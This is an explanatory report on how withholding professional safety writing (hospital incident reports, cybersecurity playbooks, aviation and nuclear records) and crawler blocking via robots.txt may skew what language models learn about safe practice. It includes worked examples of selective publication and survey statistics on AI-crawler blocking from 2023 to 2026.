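# What AI models fail to learn when security-sensitive professional writing is withheld from training

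## How a model's expectations about safe practice depend on its training text

Professional safety writing includes the incident reports, near-miss reports, internal safety procedures and, in computer security, playbooks for handling attacks that practitioners write for each other. Organisations keep much of it private. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn about the world mostly from text, so they may have learned a lot about disasters and little about the ordinary work that prevents them. It is an open question whether this gives them wrong expectations about how competent people handle risk.

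Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward picks up a bag of potassium chloride at the wrong concentration, and a colleague notices before anyone connects it to the patient. The ward manager describes the incident to a chatbot and asks what to do next. A sensible reply might be to keep the bag, file a report, check whether other wards hold the same stock and find out why two different bags look alike. A poor reply would be to remind the nurse to be careful. Which reply the model gives depends in part on the text it was trained on.

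### From corpus to answer

A model's expectations about safe practice come mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when a prediction is off. In post-training, which follows, developers show the model good answers to instructions and reward the outputs that people prefer. Post-training strongly affects whether the ward manager gets a plan, a lecture or a suggestion to call a lawyer.

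A model can also receive text after training through retrieval, in which the surrounding software gives the model relevant documents when someone uses it. If a hospital has connected its own incident policy, the model can work from that policy even though it wasn't in the training text.

"Prior" here means what a model expects, or tends to do, before it has the facts of the particular case. (Researchers who study what models learn from writing about AI use "alignment prior" in a narrower, formal sense.) *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) defines this kind of prior as the fraction of a subject's appearances in the corpus in which a given association also appears. If a hypothetical corpus held 100 passages about mixed-up infusion bags, and the hospital disciplined the nurse in 80 of them, the prior for discipline would be 0.8. The model goes wrong when it follows the common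 association even though the details in the prompt favour a rarer one.

Counting a model's outputs has limits, because an output can mean several things. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that simply continues a sentence about the toss will reproduce whatever people tend to write about coins. A model rewarded for predicting the toss correctly should answer heads every time. Neither output gives the chance of heads, and the paper argues that the model has to state that probability explicitly. Similarly, a model that always predicts that a second check on the ward will catch the mistake may have an accurate estimate of how often such checks fail, or no estimate at all.

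### Three ways for text to go missing

Unpublished text was never on the open web. The ward's incident file, for example, sits on a hospital server, where staff log in to read it. Crawler-blocked text is on the open web, but the site turns away crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. Sites usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may collect which pages. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Developer-filtered text is text the developer collected and then removed, perhaps because it was toxic or, in an example from Bengio and colleagues, because it contained dangerous knowledge.

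A robots.txt file has no bearing on documents behind a login, such as a hospital ward's incident reports. A rise in the number of sites that block AI crawlers is therefore no evidence that models are losing incident reports, most of which they never had. Likewise, the "data compliance gap" (how much worse a model performs if its developers train it only on sites that permit crawling) doesn't measure the effect of missing internal files.

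The remedies also differ. Only the hospital can release its incident file, and only the site owner can admit a crawler. A developer who filters out text still has it, and can train one model with it and another without it. Filtering is therefore by far the easiest of the three cases to study, but researchers should be careful when applying results from filtered text to hospital files.

Some knowledge is missing from training text because nobody wrote it down. Obvious events happen all the time but are rarely mentioned, a pattern called reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) traces the term to 2013 work by Gordon and Van Durme. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard example that "people murder" is a more likely pair of words in text than "people breathe". They studied image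 captions, which seldom describe where objects stand in relation to each other. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection, actually convey this spatial information. Models trained on captions did badly at spatial questions, and neither more data nor bigger models fixed the problem. Captions written to instructions that asked for the missing information did help. Routine checks that work are a bit like breathing in that people rarely mention them, and releasing every hospital's files would not recover the checks that nobody recorded.

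### Facts, discrimination and habit

If the ward manager's model does lack something, it could be facts, such as that two suppliers ship different concentrations in near-identical bags. It could also be the ability to tell good practice from bad, so that the model cannot pick the stronger plan when one separates the products in the storeroom and the other retrains the nurse. Or the model could have that ability but lack the habit of using it, so that it picks the right plan when someone shows it both but still writes "remind staff to be careful" when nobody does.

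Models can fail to produce an answer that they can recognise, at least with simple facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about facts from Wikipedia in both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club did this band first play). Nearly all the models did worse when the question reversed the order in the source text, but they did no worse on reversed questions when given a list of possible answers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model answers questions about each component correctly but chooses the wrong item once the prompt contains more detail.

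Missing text probably affects the three unequally, though this is inference. Facts about one hospital's storeroom may exist only in that hospital's files. A model can learn discrimination from textbooks, regulators' guidance and accident investigations, which explain good practice at length. Habit depends a good deal on post-training, where a developer can reward careful answers without having any incident reports. A test of factual recall could therefore show a large loss in a model that still gives good advice on the ward, and the opposite could also happen.

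### A worked example of selective publication

In an invented example, a group of hospitals encounters 1,000 hazards in a year. Staff who follow the safety procedure catch 950 of them, and the other 50 become accidents. The hospitals file the catches internally and make 10 of them public. Accidents bring inquests, lawsuits and reporters, and 40 of the 50 become public.

| | All hazards | Public record | Share that became public |
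|---|---|---|---|
| Staff caught it | 950 | 10 | about 1% |
| It became an accident | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Share caught | 95% | 20% | |

The procedure works 95% of the time, but in only 20% of the public record. Bayes' rule gives the same figure and shows what drives it. The chance that staff caught a hazard, given that the case is public, is the chance of a catch times the chance that a catch becomes public, divided by the overall chance that a case becomes public:

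(0.95 × 10/950) ÷ (0.95 × 10/950 + 0.05 × 40/50) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20

Catches outnumber accidents 19 to 1, but an accident is 76 times as likely as a catch to become public. Since 19 divided by 76 is one quarter, the public record contains one catch for every four accidents.

If the hospitals publish one case in ten regardless of outcome, the record holds 95 catches and 5 accidents, and the procedure works in 95% of the published cases. That matches the success rate across all cases, because catches and accidents are published at the same rate. Losing nine tenths of the text adds the ordinary noise of a smaller sample but doesn't otherwise make the record misleading. The record misleads when publication depends on the outcome, so the amount of text withheld is a poor guide to whether a model will form wrong expectations.

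A model would have to count very naively to believe the 20%, and there are reasons to expect better. Anyone who knows the factor of 76 can correct for it and recover 19 to 1, and there is plenty of public text about how accidents make the news and near misses don't. Accident investigators also usually write down what staff should have done, so even a record full of failures can teach the right procedure. But such a record distorts the sense of how often the procedure works and how often people follow it.

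Scientific publishing is a real example of selection in the opposite direction, because successes are published more often than failures. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues between ordinary psychology papers and Registered Reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the result. Positive results made up 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The two groups did not test the same hypotheses, which may account for some of the 52-point difference, but probably not all of it.

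Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures this distortion as the "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. The rough estimate for psychology is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. For the hospitals, the formula would give a gap of zero, because every report in the invented record is accurate and the distortion lies entirely in which cases became public. A measure for safety writing has to compare the public cases with all cases, so somebody has to open the files. Chauhan also points out that retrieval cannot find results that nobody indexed, which applies equally to safety writing.

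### Why models learn rare material poorly

Even when publication is even-handed, a model learns facts from a body of writing less reliably if most of that writing is withheld. If only a tenth is published, each fact in it appears about a tenth as often in the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, explains why this matters. The survey's definition of rare knowledge includes sparsely documented procedures such as diagnostic workflows. The expected size of the training adjustment for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A rare fact therefore produces only a few small adjustments, and later adjustments from common material can overwrite them.

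Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and estimated how often each fact occurred in it. The models were right 26 to 33% of the time on facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times, and 79 to 89% of the time on more frequent facts.

The decline can also be abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied their share of the corpus. A model with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less, and about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, a smaller model was shown each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. They attribute this to limited capacity, which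 a model uses where it most reduces overall error. Below some threshold, learning the biographies reduces error less than learning other text. The threshold falls as models grow, so these percentages do not transfer to today's far larger systems. One of their remedies was to train on fewer biographies, each repeated more often, which led to more memorised facts. Incident reports already have some of this repetition, because a hundred reports of the same mix-up repeat the same lesson, even if each storeroom appears only once.

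Even large models do worse on topics with little written about them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list real scholarly references on 24 topics and scored the lists for accuracy and relevance. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The study is correlational, and the researchers had no access to the training corpora.

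Large models may miss rare facts more because they fail to recall them than because they never stored them. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro could complete the original passage for 94.5% of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from popular ones. When asked plain questions about the facts it had stored, it answered 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model write out its reasoning first closed a good part of that gap. Across reasoning models, this recovered 40 to 65% of stored facts that had not come up directly, but no more than about a fifth of facts the models had not stored. A better prompt or more reasoning may therefore be enough when a safety practice appears in a handful of public documents. If the practice is described only in unpublished files, the model has little to recover, and somebody has to supply the document.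 Smith and colleagues likewise recommend retrieval for the rarest topics. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that rare facts remain difficult to learn even with substantial fine-tuning, which makes later training a weaker fix.

All of these experiments concern facts, mostly encyclopedic ones, and Smith and colleagues say that procedural knowledge remains untested. Nobody appears to have tested the central question directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with professional safety writing and one without, and comparing how they judge risk. Selective publication is far better documented in science, but even there Lee presents its effect on models as a hypothesis. Lee proposes giving models only what investigators knew at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking for each trial's probability of success, and comparing the answers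 with the actual results. A hospital with complete records could run the same test on its past hazards, hiding the outcomes and asking a model how likely staff were to catch each one. This would show whether the model expects too many accidents, but tracing that error to missing reports would still require comparing models trained with and without them.

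## Incident reports, procedures and playbooks that are never published

Running that test takes complete records, and whether they exist varies by field. In the United States, whose law shapes most of the examples here, airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals all keep extensive records. The public sees a fair part of the airline and nuclear records, but hospitals keep most of theirs confidential. After a cyberattack, the victim's lawyers often make sure that nobody writes a full report.

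| Field | What practitioners write | Who may read it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Response playbooks, warnings to other companies, sometimes a report on how an attack happened | The victim's lawyers, some of its staff, trusted partners | Breach notices, government advisories, voluntary accounts |
| Aviation | Reports by crews and controllers, flight data, accident files | The airline, its regulator, usually the union | Anonymised reports, full accident investigations |
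| Nuclear power | Event reports, peer reviews of plants, shared lessons | The regulator for event reports, the industry for the rest | Event reports, inspection findings |
| Hospitals | Incident reports and analyses of causes | The hospital and an outside safety organisation | Statistics, safety alerts, some state reports |

### Cybersecurity

A company that discovers an intrusion usually hires outside investigators to find out how the attackers got in. The investigators' findings would help other companies, but also anyone who sues the company that was attacked. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The company can withhold documents protected by attorney-client privilege, which extends to consultants who help a lawyer give legal advice, or by work-product immunity, which covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect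 a lawsuit. The company's lawyer often hires the investigators so that these protections can apply.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how legal privilege affects the written record of breaches. It draws on 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022. The companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from insurance and 5 others. Among 23 lawyers who direct the response to breaches, none always encouraged a final written report, and about half told investigators, as standard practice, not to write one.

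Many of the lawyers blamed recent court rulings, especially one from 2020 in which a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before that ruling and at most 25% do now. An investigator estimated that lawyers request a formal report in under 5% of cases, "because in such a report we would have to document all the ...". Both were describing their own caseloads, and other firms work differently.

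Lawyers also shape the reports that investigators do write. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing with lawyers for two or three days about whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Written recommendations worry lawyers most. If investigators list nine fixes and the client makes three, somebody can sue over the other six after the next breach. Most of the lawyers therefore prefer to hear recommendations by phone or see them on slides.

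Which attacks get a report probably affects a model's expectations more than how many reports there are. Some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they were more willing to request a report when attackers had got past strong security, and less willing when the security was very poor, the response was negligent or a lawsuit looked likely. The written record would then overrepresent competent defenders, whereas the invented hospital record overrepresented accidents. The bias towards competent defenders is also harder to correct, because nobody wrote up many of the worst cases, so even a researcher with access to every file would miss them.

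The researchers acknowledge that their interviews, which ended in 2022, cannot establish how common any of this is, though they did reach 70% of the law firms with ties to more than two cyber insurers. Interviewees disagreed about the harm. Most lawyers thought clients were just as likely to act on spoken advice, but a sizeable minority did not, and some complained that investigators' written advice was boilerplate or a sales pitch. Investigators said a written report can help a security department get money for repairs. Insurers pay for many of the investigations, which could show them which protections work, but one of the largest US cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims.

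Companies warn each other about attacks, and many label their warnings using the Traffic Light Protocol, which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Red restricts a warning to its individual recipients. Amber lets them pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, and a stricter form of amber excludes clients. Green lets them share it with the wider security community, and clear lets anyone publish it. The labels rely on trust and have no legal force of their own. A green warning may reach thousands of specialists without appearing on a public website.

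Reports to the government mostly stay out of public view too. As of 10 November 2026, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Other organisations could report voluntarily, and a federal programme could protect what they submitted from disclosure. A broader rule would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It had been under White House review since 1 October. Even if the rule takes effect, it should add little to training text, because the 2022 act behind it exempts the reports from public-records requests.

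The legal protection for companies that share information about threats could also expire. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure kept the liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend them through 2035.

### Aviation, nuclear power and hospitals

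Aviation has the richest public record of the four. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings along with much of the evidence. By law, investigators' factual findings are admissible in a lawsuit for damages but the board's report is not, so the board can write the kind of sentence that the cybersecurity lawyers spent days trying to remove.

Since 1976 NASA has also run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others about things that went wrong or nearly did. NASA strips out identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

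Airlines also run confidential programmes. In one kind, a committee from the company, the regulator and usually the union reviews employees' reports. In another, analysts study data recorded on ordinary flights. Airlines forward many of the employee reports to NASA, so the confidential and public systems overlap. But a reader who finds one pilot's public account of a rushed landing will not find the flight data showing how many other crews rushed theirs, or the airline's debate about whether to change its training. NASA warns that its reports are voluntary and that nobody should calculate accident rates from them. The public collection is very large, but it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate, which the invented hospitals had.

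For decades, nuclear plant operators have had to report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under federal rules, such as a shutdown required by the plant's operating limits. The operator must explain the sequence of events, the cause, the safety consequences, the corrective action and any similar earlier events, and the commission publishes the report. These reports are about as close as public writing comes to what practitioners write for each other. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's rules, with final versions due by November 2026, so details of the requirement may have changed.

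The nuclear industry also keeps confidential records through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect and grade plants, and shares lessons among its members in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, partly so that the industry would keep supplying them. The public learns about events serious enough that the law requires plants to report them. INPO's members also learn how well each plant runs day to day, which is closer to what a model would need to know what competent practice looks like.

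The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes a hospital's incident reports and analyses privileged and confidential if the hospital prepares them to send to a federally listed patient safety organisation. This protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so after a mix-up with potassium chloride, a family can generally find out which drug the nurse gave, but not the hospital's own explanation of why the two bags looked alike.

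An incident's lesson can be published even when the report is kept confidential. In 1998 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, reviewed ten deaths involving potassium chloride that hospitals had reported to it. It then published an alert advising hospitals to remove the concentrated drug from wards. The advice has since spread through textbooks and guidelines, so a model's training data probably repeats it many times without including any of the files behind it. The alert could not show how often a ward's ordinary checks had caught the same mistake.

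Public investigation can also depend on a small budget. The US Chemical Safety Board does for chemical plants roughly what the transportation board does for aircraft. The White House had tried to abolish it in five earlier budget requests when Congress gave it $14 million to last until 30 September 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* contains a new proposal to eliminate its funding. OPB (2026), an Oregon public broadcaster, reported in May that Republicans in Congress wanted to keep the board but cut its funding by more than 40%. The board was still working in November, when it renewed a warning about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026). Cybersecurity briefly had a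 similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which published three reports before the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

### What a public summary leaves out

A hypothetical retailer's security playbook requires the engineer on call to disconnect any server that sends more than 5 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address within an hour. The engineer can do this alone, except with the payment database, where the head of operations has to agree. Nobody may restart the server first, because someone did so in March and erased the evidence in its memory. If the intruder's login reappears while staff are restoring backups, they stop restoring.

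After an attack, a retailer might tell customers that it detected unusual activity, acted promptly to contain it and brought in outside experts. Even if all of this is true, a reader cannot tell from it how much activity counted as unusual, who decided to act, what would have made them stop, or whether the obvious first step had already failed. A model trained on thousands of such statements might learn the tone of a competent response but very little about what one involves.

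Outside researchers can rarely study real playbooks. For *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026) had access to one organisation's runbooks, the step-by-step instructions engineers follow when a computer service fails. After each incident, software compared the guidance engineers had been given with the steps that solved the problem. It flagged the gaps, and people decided what to rewrite. Over 17 weeks, the collection grew from 57 documents to 78, and from 51,920 words to 70,703.

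The wording also changed. Obligation terms such as "required" and "never" became 18.2% more frequent relative to the length of the text. Hedges such as "may" and "likely" became 9.7% more frequent, and the share of direct commands fell by 23.2%. In GitHub's public product documentation, measured once a year from 2024 to 2026, obligation terms fell by 1.0% and hedges by 3.5%.

One reading is that incidents teach people conditions and exceptions, which take both more rules and more hedging to write down. Word counts are weak evidence for that. GitHub's pages also serve a different purpose, so the contrast may be unrelated to one collection being private. D'Antonio and colleagues did not count thresholds, decision-makers or failed remedies, and nobody else can, because the runbooks are proprietary.

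Accident narratives offer a second, indirect comparison. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort each fact in an accident report into one of four roles: the work situation, an unfavourable condition, the accident itself or its consequences. The training data came from 6,040 construction accidents in a French national database. The better models averaged about 85.7% balanced accuracy, a score that gives each of the four roles equal weight. Their scores were lower and less consistent on narratives from one private company.

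Company narratives differ enough from the national ones to lower a model's performance. But the organisation, the writing style and the collection method all changed at once, and any of these could explain the drop. The four roles also don't cover decisions or failed remedies, which are the parts most relevant here. A better study would compare an internal report with a public summary of the same accident and list what the summary omits.

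### Reasons for keeping it private

A company that publishes details of its playbook to inform outsiders makes its own customers less safe, because attackers can read them too. An intruder who has seen the retailer's playbook can send 4 gigabytes an hour instead of 6 to avoid detection. Knowing that the head of operations must approve any shutdown of the payment database, the intruder can call the engineer and pretend to be the head of operations. The intruder can also use the rule about when to stop, since a login left in the right place could stall the recovery for days.

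This argument is much weaker where nobody is trying to defeat the procedure. Publishing a hospital's checks on infusion bags does not make labelling errors harder to catch. Even in cybersecurity, the most dangerous details may not be the most instructive ones. A model can learn that good teams set a limit in advance, or that a hasty restart can destroy evidence, without being trained on the specific limit of 5 gigabytes. The retailer could publish those two lessons without the number, though someone would have to edit the document and a lawyer would probably want to review it.

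The other strong reason, in hospitals as elsewhere, is that people report more when reporting cannot hurt them. The US aviation regulator started its own reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over as a neutral party the following year. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law made reporting compulsory, so protection does not explain the whole increase, but the obligation alone would probably not have worked as well.

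Forced publication could therefore make models more accurate but harm patients. Suppose a new law makes the invented hospitals publish everything, and nervous staff start reporting only one in ten of their 950 catches. If all 50 accidents still come to light, the public record will hold 95 catches and 50 accidents. A model that simply counted these cases would estimate the procedure's success rate at about 66%, much closer to the true 95% than the old record's 20%. But the hospitals would no longer hear about 855 near misses.

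Secrecy is harder to justify when it exists mainly to win lawsuits. It may still be sensible for the individual client, and a company will not be candid if it expects candour to cost it millions. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that the law should protect investigators' material whether or not a lawyer directed the work, and in exchange require the victim to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Woods and colleagues point out that protection without that requirement would make it harder for customers and shareholders to win damages from companies that mishandled their data.

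### What is already public, and what nobody wrote down

Models do see some professional safety writing. NASA's reports, the accident investigations and the nuclear event reports are all public, and together they contain a huge amount of text. Some playbooks are public too, including a set CISA published for federal agencies in 2021 and many of the runbooks used by engineers at the software company GitLab. Scarcer material includes records of routine catches that would show how often a procedure works, comparisons between ordinary plants, and frank accounts of badly handled cyberattacks.

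Models may also have learned less than they could from what is already available. In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) turned 906 public Panasonic documents, totaling 7,525 pages, into about 13,600 multiple-choice questions with answers. Much of the information was in tables and awkward layouts that ordinary text extraction tends to scramble, so they used software that preserved the layout. Further training on these questions raised small models' accuracy on unseen questions from 28.5% to 42.0%.

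The test questions came from the same collection of documents, so the gain is in knowledge of Panasonic's products, and there is no reason to assume that judgment about risk also improved. Still, a good deal of technical writing is public but poorly processed for training. Processing it better could help without any organisation revealing secrets.

Other knowledge was never written down. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that experts cannot fully put into words much of what they know. Watching experts work only partly helps, because many different accounts of their reasoning would fit what they did. Weber and Taneja list this problem among the paper's limitations, although they have a reason to play it down because they work for a company whose product tries to capture professionals' methods.

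The incident report may record that the nurse's colleague spotted the wrong bag but not what made her look, and she may not know herself. Opening websites to crawlers would not give models that knowledge, or the advice that breach investigators gave over the phone.

People might still write some of it down if asked, as happened with the image captions. An incident form could include questions about what first seemed odd, what people tried that didn't work and who decided to stop. CISA revised its form in November 2026, but the changes Mascellino describes collect more detail about the type of incident and what the attackers did, not about how the defenders made their decisions.

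## Websites that refuse AI crawlers, 2023 to 2026

Safety writing on the public web can still be missing from a model's training text if the website refuses crawlers, as many have since 2023. Newspapers do this far more than other sites. The main surveys give no separate figures for safety regulators, standards bodies, hospitals or security firms.

### How a website turns a crawler away

A robots.txt file sits at a standard address on a website, and a cooperative crawler reads it before collecting anything else. This rule closes an entire site to GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training text:

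```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the second gives the part of the site it should not visit. A slash by itself means every page, while "/archive/" means only the archive. An asterisk (a wildcard) in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler that has no rule of its own.

Site owners have to know the name of a company's crawler to block it, and some get it wrong. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of websites had blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it doesn't use, but not ClaudeBot, the one it does use.

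A crawler can ignore robots.txt, so some site owners also block crawlers at the server. Programs normally give their name when they request a page, and the server can return an error to those the owner wants to block. According to *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026), server blocking is the way to stop programs that fetch a page when a chatbot user asks about it, since most of them ignore robots.txt. A regulator that bans only GPTBot may therefore keep its accident reports out of OpenAI's future training, while ChatGPT can still look them up for a user.

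Server blocks can keep out more crawlers than the site's owner intended. At Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, Fox warns that choosing to block AI training also keeps out the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft. A web host or a company's legal team may also have switched on a block that the people running the site don't know about.

Terms of service are a contract with the site's users. They can draw distinctions that robots.txt can't, such as allowing academic but not commercial use, but most crawlers ignore them. They are mainly useful if the owner later wants to sue. They also often conflict with the site's robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues found that about 35% of the text from the largest sources in C4, a widely used training corpus, came from sites whose terms prohibited crawling but whose robots.txt didn't restrict it.

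*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, obeyed websites' robots.txt files. One of those studies found only moderate compliance among AI crawlers more broadly, partly because some programs were using another crawler's name.

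Even if every crawler obeyed these bans, developers would still have the text they had already collected. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a site that banned AI crawlers in 2023 may still be in it. Crawlers can also find copies on other sites. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because other sites quote and repost what people write. A widely repeated safety alert, like the one about potassium chloride, would still be available to crawlers if the website that first published it blocked them, but a long, recent investigation report that nobody has copied might not be.

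### The first year of blocking

In August 2023, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and instructions for blocking it. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that the number of sites with a rule for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 that month and reached 578,000 by November.

Longpre and colleagues estimated how much training text the blocking sites supply, because a count of sites gives a personal blog the same weight as a national newspaper. They started with C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora built from Common Crawl. From each they took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, about 3,950 in total after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 domains chosen at random from those found in all three. They used an archive of old web pages to get monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from January 2016 to April 2024. Annotators sorted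 the large sites, and 2,000 of the random ones, by type.

"Consent in Crisis" estimates that by April 2024, robots.txt rules closed off at least 5% of all tokens (words or pieces of words) in the three corpora it examined, up from about 1% a year earlier. For tokens from the most important domains, the share rose from under 3% to at least 25%.

The study counted a site's text as restricted if the site fully shut out at least one of the organisations it tracked. Much of that text was therefore still open to other developers. Among C4's largest sources, sites that supplied 25.9% of the text shut out OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Small developers may have lost the least, because many site owners had never heard of their crawlers.

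Terms of service restricted much more text, roughly 45% of C4. A more detailed estimate in the paper is 43%, give or take 15 points. The margin is wide because the estimate relies on a random sample to represent millions of small sites.

News sites accounted for much of the change. Among the largest domains, the share of news text that was fully blocked rose from 3% in 2023 to nearly 45% in 2024. Longpre and colleagues expected crawlers that respect robots.txt to collect less from news sites, forums and social media, and relatively more from shops and organisations' own websites.

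That prediction matters for safety writing because practitioners mostly publish it on the websites of regulators, professional bodies and companies. Government sites supplied just under 1% of the text in each corpus, and academic sites about 3%. If newspapers block crawlers and these sites don't, safety writing will make up a slightly larger share of the remaining text.

### How blocking changes the mix

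The best evidence that blocking is uneven comes from news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived files show that the share of reputable sites doing so rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

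The share of reputable sites blocking GPTBot had stopped rising by May 2024, when it was about 53%. A year later it was 52%. Over the same twelve months, the share blocking ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42%, probably because publishers that already blocked one AI company's crawler were starting to block the others.

When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under ClaudeBot's name, servers refused the request at 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. Under an older Anthropic name, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. Robots.txt files alone therefore make misinformation sites look more open than they are, at least to ClaudeBot.

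Refusal rates also varied with a site's popularity and subject matter. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. GPTBot was refused by 10.6% of all the sites and 25.2% of the top thousand. By category, the rate was above 14% for entertainment and for news and politics, 9.0% for education and 4.0% for shopping. The news category is broad and includes many small sites. Among 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, 34.2% refused GPTBot. The rate was 55.4% for outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% for those rated low.

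They also looked for signs of this in FineWeb, a large corpus of cleaned and filtered text from Common Crawl. Sources with a high factual rating supplied 0.46% of the text in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking is a likely cause, but the releases could also differ for other reasons, such as which pages Common Crawl chose to visit.

FineWeb's general quality did not fall, however. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's most educational pages, came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether FineWeb had become less educational as a result, using the model that made the original selection. The share of text that met the model's standard rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

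Developers also get some of the blocked text through licensing agreements. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* have such agreements with OpenAI and allow its crawlers while blocking others.

In the example of the invented hospitals, the effect of blocking depends on which sites block. The hospitals' public record held 10 hazards that staff caught and 40 accidents, so the procedure appeared to work in 20% of cases. Suppose 30 of the accidents appear only in newspapers, and newspapers close 60% of those articles to crawlers. A crawler then collects 12 of the 30, along with the other 10 accidents and the 10 caught hazards. The procedure now appears to work in 10 of 32 cases, or 31%, which is slightly closer to the true rate of 95% even though the model has less text. If the hospitals' own websites blocked crawlers instead, and the 10 caught hazards appeared nowhere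 else, a crawler would find only accidents.

### Why the figures for 2026 disagree

AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026) reports a late November census of the 10,000 most popular websites. It first put the share of sites blocking GPTBot at 25.2%, then corrected this to 16.8% four days later.

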